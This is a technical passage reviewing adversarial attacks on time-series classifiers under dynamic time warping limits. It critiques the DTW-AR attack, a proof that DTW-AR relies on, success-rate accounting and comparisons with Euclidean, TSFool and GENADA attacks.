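A DTW limit of 0.5 permits the delay and forbids the bump, which no Euclidean limit can do. A DTW limit of 1 or more permits both. The advantage of DTW is that it can rank changes by size differently from Euclidean distance, but a badly chosen limit loses this advantage. Once the DTW limit is smaller than the Euclidean one, neither set of permitted changes necessarily contains the other, so the theorem no longer determines which attacker is stronger.

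Choosing the limit $\delta$ is harder because the same value can permit different perturbed signals for two originals that DTW treats as identical. Jain shows that repeating samples in a series never brings it closer to any other series and may move it further away. For instance, $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ have a DTW distance of zero, but $(0,0,2)$ is at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second. A limit of 1 therefore permits changing the first signal to $(0,0,2)$, but not the second. Jain fixes this by collapsing each run of repeated samples to a single sample before computing DTW, which gives both signals the same distance to any third one. Used as a limit, however, this distance would let an attacker raise a long plateau and have it count as a change to one sample.

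### Does DTW suit time series better?

Belkhouja and colleagues could reply that their case also rests on how well DTW separates the classes. They report nearest-neighbour classification results only for DTW, but other researchers have run the same kind of classifier with both DTW and Euclidean distance.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Nearest Neighbour Time Series Classification* (2014) found a significant difference in accuracy between the two distances and recommended that researchers stop using the Euclidean version as a standard benchmark. It also found no sign that the difference disappears with more training data, though few of its datasets were large. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) runs the same comparison on 30 datasets with several channels. With one path shared by all channels, DTW is more accurate than Euclidean distance on 21 of them, less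 accurate on seven and equal on two. The results are less one-sided on the five datasets that Belkhouja and colleagues use for their main experiments:

| Dataset | Euclidean distance | DTW, separate path per channel | DTW, shared path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Epilepsy | 66.7% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| ERing | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Heartbeat | 62.0% | 65.9% | 71.7% |
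| RacketSports | 86.8% | 84.2% | 80.3% |

DTW does much better on Epilepsy, somewhat better on Heartbeat and worse on RacketSports. The other two datasets provide little evidence. Accuracy on AtrialFibrillation is poor throughout, and the three identical scores on ERing look like a fault in the benchmark, since Belkhouja and colleagues report 85% there for nearest-neighbour DTW.

The two sources also disagree about Epilepsy, where Belkhouja and colleagues report 56% and the archive reports 96.4%. The archive's result suggests that their low figure comes from their settings or data split, and that DTW captures the differences between these classes well. Of the five datasets, Epilepsy best supports their view.

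But like the maps of the classes, it concerns only ordinary recordings. A more direct test would use adversarial signals and set each measure's budget separately, at the level where attacks fool the classifier on, say, 70% of the signals. Readers who don't know the original labels would classify the altered signals. The claim about bias would gain support if more of the DTW signals than the Euclidean ones kept their class. Comparing the two measures at the same $\delta$ cannot settle this, because the DTW set then contains all the Euclidean failures and possibly more.

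The test would also have to include datasets where timing carries the meaning, since a free delay could change the class there.

### How a warping window changes the permitted set

Widening the warping window $w$ never raises the DTW value, so a wider window permits every change that a narrower one does. At $w = 0$, the permitted changes are the same as under the Euclidean limit.

In the six-sample series with its spike at the third step, a DTW limit of zero permits one signal at $w = 0$, six at $w = 1$ and all ten at $w = 2$. With $w = 1$, the spike can move or spread by at most one step in either direction.

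The window also restricts the values an attacker can use. Every altered sample must align with an original sample at most $w$ steps away, so its value must lie within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of that sample's value. A high value on a flat stretch adds a lot to the DTW distance unless the original has a peak within $w$ steps.

A window that suits database search may be much too wide for limiting adversarial changes. Each recording in AtrialFibrillation has 640 time steps, covering five seconds at 128 samples per second. Lemire mentions a tenth of the series length as a typical window, which here would be 64 steps, or half a second. At 75 beats per minute a heartbeat takes 0.8 seconds, so an attacker could move a peak by more than half a beat. A limit in milliseconds, based on how much the timing varies between harmless recordings, would be easier to justify.

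Belkhouja and colleagues also found that a path near the corners of the alignment table, far from the diagonal, produced a signal that no longer resembled the original. They therefore kept their attack's paths within what they call a safe range, which implies that an unrestricted DTW limit permits signals they would not accept. But they restricted only the search, and their definition of the permitted set still has no window.

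A window also helps with converting budgets, at least for one signal at a time. Let $\Delta_i$ be the largest difference between $x_i$ and any sample of $x$ within $w$ steps of it, and let $R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$. Lemire's bounds then imply, for DTW with the square root,

$$\|x - z\|_2 \le R + DTW_w(x, z).$$

We can show this by moving each altered sample that lies outside the local range of $x$ to the nearest edge of that range. The total move is at most the DTW distance, and the resulting series is at most $R$ from $x$. So if a model's decision is safe within a Euclidean distance $r > R$, it is also safe within a DTW distance of $r - R$.

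Liu and colleagues use the same $R$ to derive a safe DTW distance larger than $r - R$, namely $\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$, where $M$ is the largest $\Delta_i$. Their proof assumes the worst case puts all the change beyond the local range at one time step, but spreading it over many steps can be worse. Take 100 samples that alternate between 0 and 1, with $w = 1$ and $r = 10.99$, so that $R = 10$ and $M = 1$. Their formula gives a safe DTW distance of 3.67. But replacing each 0 with 1.1 and each 1 with −0.1 produces a signal at a DTW distance of at most 1.85 and a Euclidean distance of 11, which exceeds the safe limit $r$. The bound $r - R$ is 0.99, which correctly excludes this signal.

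Neither formula gives any protection when $r$ is at most $R$, and $R$ grows with the window. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on records of server activity. As $w$ rose from 2 to 10, the share of inputs with any guaranteed DTW distance fell from 82.75% to 71.05% for sequences of 50 samples, and from 48.50% to 33.33% for sequences of 200 samples.

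## How is an attack built under a DTW limit?

The usual attacks follow a gradient, which measures how each small change to the signal affects the network's output and the size of the perturbation. The effect on size is trivial to compute under Euclidean distance but awkward under DTW, because the alignment with the smallest total distance can switch while the attack is altering the signal. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists attacks that respect the structure of time series as an important research challenge.

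Belkhouja and colleagues describe two ways to build an attack under a DTW limit. One uses a smooth approximation of DTW in Carlini and Wagner's method. The other, their own DTW-AR, picks one alignment path at random and keeps it throughout the attack.

### The direct attack with Soft-DTW

Both attacks are targeted and use the same classification loss. If $S_y(z)$ is the score that the network gives class $y$ before it turns scores into probabilities, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants, the loss is

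$$L_{label}(z) = \max\Big\{\max_{y \ne t} S_y(z) - S_t(z),\; \rho\Big\}.$$

The classification loss is negative once the target class leads. Belkhouja and colleagues set its floor $\rho$ to −5, so the loss stops rewarding the attack for extending the lead beyond 5, where the target is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. They want this margin because it helps the example fool other networks too.

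The second term measures distance. DTW has no gradient where two paths tie for cheapest, so Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum over path costs with a soft minimum. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) gives it as

$$\min{}^{\beta}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = -\beta \log \sum_i e^{-a_i/\beta},$$

where the $a_i$ are the costs of all possible paths. Every path contributes, the cheap ones most, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the result approaches ordinary DTW.

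Because of the smoothing, Soft-DTW can be negative, and with squared differences the closest series to a given one is generally some other series (*Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, 2020). For a flat signal of six samples compared with itself, the differences along each of the 1,683 paths sum to zero, so with $\beta = 1$ the Soft-DTW is $-\log 1683 \approx -7.43$. For the two-sample series $(0,3)$ with $\beta = 10$, the closest series is about $(0.63, 2.37)$. A Soft-DTW penalty can therefore flatten a signal slightly even where this doesn't help fool the classifier. With $\beta = 1$ the shift in the two-sample example is below 0.001, so a small $\beta$ mostly avoids the flattening.

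Belkhouja and colleagues have two other objections. The first is computation time, because Soft-DTW has to fill the whole table at every step. For a 640-sample AtrialFibrillation recording, the table has 409,600 cells, which adds up to about 2 billion over 5,000 steps, the maximum they allow DTW-AR.

Their second objection is that the attack finds only one adversarial example per signal, whereas adversarial training benefits from many. A single run from a fixed starting point does find only one, but an attacker could start from several slightly different copies of the signal and might find several examples.

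A more basic weakness is that the attack starts from the original signal, whose best alignment with itself is the diagonal path. As the previous section showed, every other path has a total squared difference of at least half the smallest squared gap between neighbouring samples, so the diagonal remains the best path as long as the squared Euclidean change is below that amount. With a small $\beta$, the attack therefore begins as an ordinary Euclidean attack, and it exploits timing only if the classifier's gradient happens to push it in that direction.

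### How DTW-AR works

DTW-AR forces the search off the diagonal. It draws a random alignment path $P$, copies the original signal $x$, and then changes the copy $z$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$L(z) = L_{label}(z) + \alpha_1\, dist_P(x,z) - \alpha_2\, dist_{diag}(x,z).$$

Here $dist_P$ is the sum of the differences between the samples that $P$ matches, and $dist_{diag}$ is the same sum for the diagonal path. The published settings are a learning rate of 0.01, at most 5,000 steps, and $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$.

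DTW is the smallest total distance along any alignment path, so the total distance along a chosen path $P$, $dist_P$, is at least as large. Keeping $dist_P$ below a limit therefore keeps DTW below it. Because the path is fixed, the attack doesn't need to fill the DTW table. It only computes distances for the pairs on the path, at most 1,279 for two 640-sample signals.

The path also determines how the signal is warped. For example, the path that aligned the six-sample series $(0,0,3,0,0,0)$ with its delayed copy matches the spike to a zero twice when both signals are still the original, so $dist_P$ is 18. Gradient descent on $dist_P$ lowers it to zero by moving the spike one step later, even before the classifier has any influence. Another path would move or stretch the spike differently. The attacker can also choose a path by hand to control which part of the signal shifts.

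It makes sense to try many paths because different paths reach different parts of the DTW set, but a typical random path may not be useful. In the six-sample series, only 138 of the 1,683 paths can reach a cost of zero. Each of the others matches some altered sample to both the spike and a zero, which costs at least 4.5 whatever value that sample takes. If every path were equally likely, about 92% of draws would leave no permitted signal under a limit below 4.5.

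Paths near the corners of the table preserve the original series worst. The most extreme path matches the first original sample to every altered sample, and then every remaining original sample to the last altered one. For the six-sample series, the lowest-cost signal along this path is $(0,0,0,0,0,0.5)$, which no longer has the spike. Belkhouja and colleagues rule out such paths by setting a safe range that excludes parts of the table near the top-left and bottom-right corners of their plot.

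The last term of the loss rewards Euclidean distance from the original, to steer the attack toward signals not covered by training on Euclidean perturbations. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the result may lie close to the original under both DTW and Euclidean distance. Belkhouja and colleagues found that a non-zero $\alpha_2$ produced examples that more often fooled networks trained on Euclidean perturbations.

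### The algorithm has no limit, only a penalty

The definition of an adversarial example includes a budget $\delta$, and the overview of DTW-AR lists $\delta$ as an input, but Algorithm 1, which gives the procedure, does not. The algorithm never compares the signal with a limit or brings it back within one. It returns the signal from the step with the lowest value of the two distance terms, and even that signal may exceed $\delta$.

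Liu and colleagues instead define their attacker by a hard limit $\delta$ on the DTW distance between the original and the altered signal. They need this limit because their guarantee covers only changes up to a certain size. DTW-AR could easily meet it. If the final path cost is at most $\delta$, the signal is valid. If not, the attacker can calculate the exact DTW distance and, if that also exceeds $\delta$, discard the signal or rerun the attack with a larger $\alpha_1$.

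The check matters because with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ the penalty can disappear. Suppose the path matches an altered sample $z_j$ to just one original sample, $x_i$. With squared differences and both weights at 0.5, the two distance terms for $z_j$ are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z_j - x_i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_j - x_j)^2 = (x_j - x_i)\,z_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_i^2 - x_j^2).$$

The $z_j^2$ terms cancel. If $x_i = x_j$, which happens wherever the path runs along the diagonal or the signal is flat, the expression is zero, and the attacker can change the sample by any amount without penalty. If the two values differ, the expression is linear in $z_j$ and has no minimum.

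For the delayed spike, the score keeps falling as the spike grows past its original height. The path matches $z_4$ to the original spike, $x_3 = 3$, while $x_4 = 0$, so the expression becomes $4.5 - 3z_4$. A spike of height 3, which is a clean delay, scores −4.5, but a spike of height 100 scores −295.5. If only these terms act on the sample, each step at the published learning rate raises $z_4$ by 0.03, and after 5,000 steps the spike's height is 150. The rule for choosing the final signal makes this worse, because it selects the signal with the lowest score.

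Samples that the path matches to two or more original samples are still penalized. In this example, the penalty for the last sample is 0.5 times the square of its change. Making $\alpha_1$ larger than $\alpha_2$ gives every sample a minimum, though often at the wrong value. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, the minimum for the delayed spike is at a height of 6, twice the original.

The runaway growth depends on squaring the differences. Belkhouja and colleagues allow any measure of difference between matched samples, and report that the choice among three standard norms did not affect performance. With absolute differences, the terms for $z_4$ become $0.5|z_4 - 3| - 0.5|z_4|$, which levels off at −1.5 once the spike reaches height 3, so making it taller is neither rewarded nor penalized. With either squared or absolute differences, then, some samples have no amplitude penalty at the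 default weights.

The paper's plot of the loss doesn't show this problem, because the distance it plots includes only the $\alpha_1$ term. The plot covers the first 100 steps on AtrialFibrillation signals, where the classification loss reaches its floor before the attack has minimised the distance. Belkhouja and colleagues conclude from this that the two parts need no rescaling. The greater success with a non-zero $\alpha_2$ is also hard to interpret, since larger amplitude changes could explain some of it.

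### Is the cost of a random path equal to DTW?

The cost along a path is always at least as large as the DTW distance, but it could be far larger. The DTW-AR paper claims in Theorem 2 that if a signal minimises the cost along a random path, that path is also the lowest-cost one, so its cost equals the DTW distance and minimising one is equivalent to minimising the other. CySER's 2025 teaching slides, *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, still present this result, calling it a "tight approximation".

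Two samples are enough to refute it. Let $x = (0,3)$ and let the path be (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), so that it matches the second altered sample to both originals. With squared differences, the cost is

$$dist_P(x,z) = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + (3 - z_2)^2.$$

The minimum is at $z = (0, 1.5)$, where the path cost is $2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5$. This is twice the DTW distance of 2.25, which is the cost of the diagonal path that matches 1.5 only to 3.

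With absolute differences, any $z_2$ between 0 and 3 gives the same minimum path cost of 3. This includes $z_2 = 3$, which is the original signal, so the path cost can be 3 even when the DTW distance is zero.

The proof wrongly minimises the difference for each matched pair separately. An altered sample that belongs to two pairs can't equal both original values unless they are the same, and every path other than the diagonal contains such a sample. The costs still agree if each of these samples is matched only to equal original values, as in the delayed spike. Even so, minimising DTW is not equivalent to minimising the path cost. Without a classifier, the first can return the original signal, while the second returns a warped one.

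Belkhouja and colleagues also offer experimental support, using a score they call PathSim. To compute it, they count the steps from each cell of one path to the nearest cell of the other, add these up in both directions and divide by $2T$. Identical paths score zero. On the ECG200 heartbeats, the score between the random path and the optimal path, averaged over several random paths, falls towards zero as the attack proceeds. They report similar patterns on other datasets.

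This is decent evidence that the altered signal usually takes on the warp that the random path prescribes, but weaker evidence that the path cost is close to the DTW distance. For example, suppose a series of 96 samples, the length of an ECG200 trace, jumps from 0 to 3 halfway, and the path follows the diagonal except at the jump, where it makes the same detour as in the two-sample example. The best altered signal has a single sample at 1.5, and its path cost of 4.5 is twice its DTW distance of 2.25. Yet the PathSim between the two paths is $1/192$, or about 0.005, which would look like zero on most plots.

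For smooth signals the theorem may be nearly right. In a sine of height 1 with 100 samples per period, merging two neighbouring samples adds at most about 0.002 to the distance along a path, so a path with a few scattered merges overstates DTW only slightly. A heartbeat is mostly smooth but has a sharp peak, where the same merge adds far more. The theorem also leaves out the classification loss and the $\alpha_2$ term, and both affect the signal that DTW-AR returns.

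The path cost is still an upper bound on the DTW distance, so an attacker who enforces $dist_P \le \delta$ never breaks the DTW limit, but may reject signals that the limit permits. Reporting the size of a change requires an exact DTW calculation on the final signal, because the path cost may overstate it.

### Many solutions, and how long they take

Belkhouja and colleagues tested whether random paths yield different adversarial examples. They ran DTW-AR on the same signal with several paths and calculated the share of results that differed from all the others by more than a threshold. The shares below are for their lowest and highest thresholds.

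| Dataset | Distinct by Euclidean distance (0.01 / 0.1) | Distinct by DTW (0.01 / 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 98% / 87% | 100% / 98% |
| Epilepsy | 99% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| ERing | 99% / 93% | 100% / 98% |
| Heartbeat | 99% / 92% | 100% / 98% |
| RacketSports | 99% / 92% | 100% / 96% |

The attack doesn't keep returning the same signal, but the distance thresholds are low for such large inputs. A Heartbeat recording has 61 channels and 405 time steps, or 24,705 values, so two versions are 0.1 apart in Euclidean distance if each value differs by just 0.0006. Examples this similar would add little to a training set. The table also doesn't show that all the examples lie within one DTW budget, because the algorithm doesn't enforce one.

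More examples count as distinct under DTW than under Euclidean distance, which is odd. If DTW sums squared differences, two signals within 0.1 of each other in Euclidean distance are at most 0.01 apart in DTW, so the share of distinct examples could only be equal or lower under DTW. The experiment most likely used unsquared differences. The runaway spike would then not occur, but the mismatch between path cost and DTW would be worse. The theorem that the DTW set contains the Euclidean one also wouldn't apply to the experiment, because it requires squared differences.

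Belkhouja and colleagues timed one step of DTW-AR against one step with exact DTW and with two faster variants, FastDTW and DTW with a warping window. DTW-AR was faster by orders of magnitude. This is consistent with the amount of computation, since a 405-step recording has 164,025 cells in the full DTW table but at most 809 pairs on a path.

DTW-AR is still slower than Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack. The gap is small for RacketSports, which has 30 time steps and 6 channels, and larger for Heartbeat. Belkhouja and colleagues attribute the gap to their loss function and plan to optimise the code. A path has fewer than twice as many pairs as the diagonal, so summing over the extra pairs should not by itself make a step several times slower.

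We also can't tell from these timings whether exact DTW would have produced better attacks. Belkhouja and colleagues say they could not run that comparison because exact DTW has no gradient, so they use Soft-DTW as the baseline. They call it a special case of DTW-AR in which $P$ is the optimal path. This is true only if $\beta$ is close to zero and the attack recomputes the path at every step, whereas DTW-AR keeps the same path throughout.

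### An earlier attack that used exact DTW

An attack with exact DTW gradients already existed. In *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures* (2018), Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues studied attacks on classifiers that compare series by DTW and similar measures. Oregi's *Advances on Time Series Analysis using Elastic Measures of Similarity* (2020) describes three such attacks in detail, against a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses DTW. To obtain a gradient, Oregi smooths the classifier by giving each training series a weight of $e^{-DTW^2}$ and treating a class's share of the total weight as its probability.

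This requires differentiating DTW itself. Oregi finds the warping path with the smallest sum, holds it fixed, and differentiates the sum along it. This gives the exact gradient wherever only one path has the smallest sum and the distance isn't zero. Recomputing the path at each step is slow, but it works, so Belkhouja and colleagues could have tested an exact attack on at least their shorter signals.

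Two of the three attacks use this gradient. DTW-FG takes one step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ that lowers the probability of the true class, and DTW-IFG divides the same length into 25 smaller steps. DTW, when defined with a square root, never exceeds Euclidean distance, so both attacks stay within a DTW limit of $\epsilon$. But because they also stay within a Euclidean limit of $\epsilon$, they never produce the delayed or stretched signals that only a DTW limit permits. DTW matters here only because the target classifier uses it.

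The third attack, DTW-BIO, does minimise DTW. It treats the DTW distance from the original and the probability of the true class as separate goals, and uses an evolutionary search to find signals for which neither can improve without worsening the other. The search keeps 100 candidates and evaluates up to 10,000 in total. Belkhouja and colleagues write that the 2018 paper proposes no attack based on an elastic measure (one that, like DTW, allows stretching in time), but DTW-BIO appears to contradict this. DTW-BIO also returns a range of solutions for each signal, although it computes exact DTW and doesn't use random paths.

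It takes a lot of computation, however, because each evaluation requires the DTW distance to the original and to every training series. With the 60 training series in Oregi's experiment, 10,000 evaluations take about 610,000 DTW calculations. Oregi chose Synthetic Control, a simulated dataset with 60 samples per series, partly to keep these calculations manageable.

DTW-BIO always fooled the classifier it was built against, but only 22% to 36% of its examples fooled classifiers trained on other parts of the dataset, compared with 60% to 78% for the two gradient attacks. Oregi attributes the difference to overfitting, but perturbation size may also explain part of it. Oregi chose the solution from each set that had only just pushed the probability of the true class below one in six, while the gradient attacks used a fixed $\epsilon$ of 4.

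Ismail Fawaz and colleagues objected that this line of work had fooled only a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset, and that such classifiers were no longer the state of the art. DTW-AR extended the idea to neural networks and many recorded datasets, and it reduced the computation per step enough to handle long signals. But unlike DTW-BIO, it does not directly control the DTW distance.

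## How often do DTW-limited attacks succeed, and is the comparison fair?

DTW-AR always succeeded against the network whose gradients it used. Against recurrent and Transformer networks that it never queried, it succeeded 65% to 98% of the time. Belkhouja and colleagues tabulate these rates without the size of the changes, so we can't tell whether a Euclidean attack that altered the signals just as much would have succeeded less often.

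### How Belkhouja and colleagues tested DTW-AR

The main experiments use five multivariate datasets. For each one, Belkhouja and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which slides short learned filters along the time axis, and used its gradients to run DTW-AR. They then tried the altered signals on five more networks that the attacker had never queried. One had a different convolutional design and ordinary training. Three had adversarial training with FGSM, PGD or Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last had stability training, which penalises a network when small disturbances to its input change its output.

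An attempt succeeds if the network outputs the target class. On the first network, DTW-AR succeeded for every signal and every target. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an attacker with no enforced budget could also succeed every time by replacing the signal with a recording from the target class that the network classifies correctly.

Transfer to an unknown network is a harder test. The results below are for two other kinds of network: an LSTM, which processes a signal one time step at a time and stores information about earlier steps, and a Transformer, which compares all time steps with each other.

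| Dataset (classes) | Network | Clean accuracy | Already in target class (estimate) | Success | Success after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation (3) | LSTM | 26% | 37% | 97% | 93% |
| | Transformer | 22% | 39% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy (4) | LSTM | 61% | 13% | 89% | 75% |
| | Transformer | 61% | 13% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing (6) | LSTM | 74% | 5% | 98% | 91% |
| | Transformer | 38% | 12% | 73% | 69% |
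| Heartbeat (2) | LSTM | 73% | 27% | 65% | 55% |
| | Transformer | 71% | 29% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports (4) | LSTM | 86% | 5% | 91% | 85% |
| | Transformer | 66% | 11% | 73% | 66% |

The estimates matter because the success rate includes signals that the network would have put in the target class anyway. If a network has clean accuracy $a$ on $k$ classes and the attacker picks the target at random from the wrong classes, these signals make up about $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the total. For the LSTM on Heartbeat they make up 27%, so a success rate of 65% guarantees only that at least 38 of every 100 signals changed class. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) counts a targeted attack as successful only if the prediction also differs from the one for the clean signal.

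Even after this correction, the transfer rates are surprisingly high. Wang and colleagues also tested LSTMs on adversarial examples that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published, which came from an iterative attack on a different type of network. Across ten datasets, the LSTMs misclassified an average of 19.54% of these examples, which is no more than their ordinary error rate of about 21%.

The datasets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. One plausible explanation for the gap is that DTW-AR makes larger changes, since it has no limit like the 0.1 per sample that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues enforced.

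Belkhouja and colleagues also tested random changes in timing by deleting a random share of the time steps and stretching the rest back to full length. These changes lowered the accuracy of a network that had not trained on them by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Networks that had trained on them still classified just 20% to 52% of DTW-AR's examples correctly. DTW-AR therefore finds changes that random warping doesn't, but its success could come from particularly harmful changes in timing or from changes in amplitude. An attack that could only repeat or merge the original samples would distinguish between these explanations.

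### What does it mean to fool a model that performs worse than guessing?

Random guessing on the three classes of AtrialFibrillation is 33% accurate. The LSTM reached 26% and the Transformer 22%. Belkhouja and colleagues warn that attacks on a classifier that cannot predict clean data give untrustworthy results, and they say they chose their main datasets because the classifier does better than guessing. Their convolutional network barely does better than guessing on AtrialFibrillation. It classified 6 of the 15 test recordings correctly (40%), and random guessing would do at least that well 38% of the time.

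The 97% success rate shows that DTW-AR can steer the LSTM's output, since the LSTM would have put only about 37% of the recordings in the target class without the attack. But the LSTM was already wrong on about three recordings in four, so the success rate doesn't show that the attack caused the errors. An LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 80% accuracy, so a more meaningful model to attack was possible.

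Epilepsy and RacketSports provide better evidence. The LSTM classifies 86% of clean RacketSports signals correctly, and DTW-AR changes the LSTM's predicted class for at least 86% of all signals.

The attack was less reliable beyond the five main datasets. When Belkhouja and colleagues ran it on the rest of the multivariate archive, its success rate was 0.5 or lower in some cases. They reply that the Euclidean attacks did no better on the same datasets, but this is a good answer only if those attacks had a comparable chance to succeed.

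### Did the Euclidean attacks get a fair chance?

Belkhouja and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ below 1 for FGSM and PGD. They explain that larger changes make adversarial training worse and may move a signal into another class, and that a small $\epsilon$ reduces the risk that the altered signal leaks its label to the network. Both precautions are sensible, but DTW-AR had no corresponding cap. On WISDM, FGSM and PGD need an $\epsilon$ of at least 2 to succeed on most signals, so a cap below 1 would have limited their success.

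The cap may not have been tight on every dataset. If $\epsilon$ limits each value separately, as it usually does in these attacks, an $\epsilon$ close to 1 allows a total Euclidean change of about 13 on RacketSports (180 values per signal) and about 157 on Heartbeat (24,705 values per signal). Whether these changes are large depends on the units of the sensors. We can't tell from $\epsilon$ alone which attack was allowed the larger change.

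A second problem with the tests against defended networks is that those networks were trained on changes that are small in Euclidean distance, while the $\alpha_2$ term rewards DTW-AR for making larger ones. Belkhouja and colleagues interpret the attack's success as evidence that Euclidean attacks have "blind spots", but it could equally mean that a network trained on small changes is weak against large ones. PGD with a larger $\epsilon$ might also fool these networks, which would be easy to test.

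A real blind spot would be a misclassified signal that is close to the original in DTW distance but far from it in Euclidean distance. Counting how many of DTW-AR's examples qualify would require the exact DTW distance of each final signal, which the transfer tables don't include.

The attacks also differ in that DTW-AR targets a particular class, while Belkhouja and colleagues treat FGSM and PGD as untargeted. This makes no difference with two classes. With six, an untargeted attack that always causes an error could produce any of five wrong classes. Counting only target hits would therefore underrate it, but counting any error as a success would favour it over DTW-AR.

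To compare DTW-AR with Soft-DTW, Belkhouja and colleagues trained one network on each attack's examples and tested each network against the other attack. DTW-AR fooled the network trained on Soft-DTW examples, but Soft-DTW did not fool the network trained on DTW-AR examples. These results depend on how useful each attack's examples are for training as well as on how strong the attack is, and DTW-AR can supply more varied examples. A direct comparison would run both attacks on the same undefended network and report the DTW distance of every result.

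Finally, nobody matched the attacks by how noticeable their changes are. Belkhouja and colleagues could have measured how often viewers spot each attack's changes, then compared success rates at settings where viewers spot them equally often. Without that comparison, a higher success rate may only reflect more visible changes.

### TSFool reports success and size side by side

Wang and colleagues do report the size of each attack's changes. Their attack, TSFool, is for recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and it chooses which signals to alter. It first looks for a signal that the network misclassifies although its shape is typical of its true class. It then takes the most similar correctly classified signal of the same class, moves it towards the misclassified one, stops just before the prediction changes, and adds a little random noise to change the prediction.

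The results below are for ECG200, a two-class dataset of heartbeats. Perturbation size is the change at each time step divided by the range of values in the dataset, summed over all time steps. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are black-box attacks that submit many queries to find the border between two classes, and Auto-Attack combines several attacks.

| Attack | Success | Size of change | Camouflage coefficient |
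|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64% | 13.91% | 1.09 |
| PGD | 67% | 9.22% | 0.97 |
| Boundary Attack | 68% | 1.81% | 0.85 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 73% | 4.41% | 0.95 |
| Auto-Attack | 74% | 8.57% | 0.98 |
| HopSkipJump | 74% | 2.39% | 0.86 |
| TSFool | 94.29% | 4.41% | 0.63 |

TSFool succeeds far more often than PGD and changes the signal about half as much. HopSkipJump makes even smaller changes but is roughly 1,450 times slower per signal.

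However, the difference in success rates is misleading. The best of the older attacks scores 74% on ECG200, which is exactly the network's accuracy on the clean signals. This is probably because an altered signal counts as a success if the network gets it wrong. In a two-class problem, an attack that flips every prediction turns the 74% correct answers into errors but also turns the 26% errors into correct answers, so it scores only 74%. On each of the other five two-class datasets in the study, at least one older attack also scores exactly the network's accuracy on clean signals.

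TSFool starts from signals that the network classifies correctly, so its success rate can reach 100%. If the older attacks' successes on ECG200 also all came from correctly classified signals, PGD fooled the network on 67 of 74 such signals (91%) and HopSkipJump fooled it on all 74. TSFool's lead over PGD would then be about 4 percentage points instead of 27.

Wang and colleagues anticipated objections to how TSFool selects signals, so they reran the older attacks on the same signals. Averaged over ten datasets, PGD's success rose from 76.84% to 81.01%, still below TSFool's 87.76%, so part of TSFool's advantage remained. HopSkipJump stayed at about 83%. If only the scoring rule were limiting it, its success should have come close to 100% on correctly classified signals. The cause of the remaining failures is unclear.

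The number of independent signals is also small. TSFool makes a batch of altered versions from each signal it selects, and the reported totals are all multiples of 20. If 20 is the batch size, the 140 altered signals for ECG200 come from seven originals, while the older attacks altered 100 originals. TSFool's 100% success rate on AtrialFibrillation would then have been measured on 20 versions of a single recording.

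Wang and colleagues report that TSFool also beats PGD when DTW measures the size of the change. This doesn't show that TSFool exploits timing, because TSFool mixes two recordings sample by sample, and a change that is small in Euclidean distance is always small in DTW too.

The last column of the table bears on whether the altered signal keeps its class. For a signal $x^*$ from class $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, the camouflage coefficient is

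$$\mathcal{C}(x^*) = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j},$$

where $m_i$ is the average signal of class $i$ and $d_i$ is the average distance of that class's signals from $m_i$. A value above 1 means that the altered signal is relatively closer to the wrong class than to its own. Wang and colleagues count an attack as at least a partial failure in that case, because the network's answer is then no longer surprising.

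TSFool does best on this measure for ECG200, with 0.63, but it averages 1.60 and 1.13 on two datasets of finger-bone outlines, so some of its successful attacks don't pass its inventors' test. The coefficient also inherits Euclidean distance's problem with delays, so a normal heartbeat that arrives late may lie far from the average of its own class.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The earliest papers on attacking neural networks for time series reported little about how similar the altered signals were to the originals. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mainly measured how much accuracy the network lost. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi's *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* trained a second network to produce the altered signals, but this approach often failed to find an adversarial example for a given target.

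Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, return to this idea to save time. They train a generator network $G$ to fool a fixed classifier. Afterwards, the generator produces a change in a single pass, without needing the classifier's gradients:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(G(x)).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change itself, and it moves every sample by exactly $\epsilon$, which is between 0.3 and 0.4 in the experiments. If normalisation gives each signal a standard deviation of 1, the Euclidean norm of the change is 30% to 40% of the signal's.

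Baronov and colleagues tested three two-class datasets with three classifiers each. GENADA changed the prediction for 18.5% to 97.3% of the signals, averaging 71% across the nine combinations. A multi-step version averaged 74%, and iterative FGSM averaged 80%. The GENADA figures are the best across several generator designs, which favours it. However, the FGSM baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been, since on one LSTM the iterative version changed only 11.3% of predictions, compared with 36.1% for the single-step version.

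*GENADA* reports no DTW distance or other similarity measure. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge visible artifacts in both their examples and FGSM's, with neither consistently smoother, and leave the problem to future work. They also calculate success rates differently from TSFool, counting every changed prediction. An attack that flips every prediction of a two-class network with 74% accuracy would score 100% under their rule and 74% under TSFool's.

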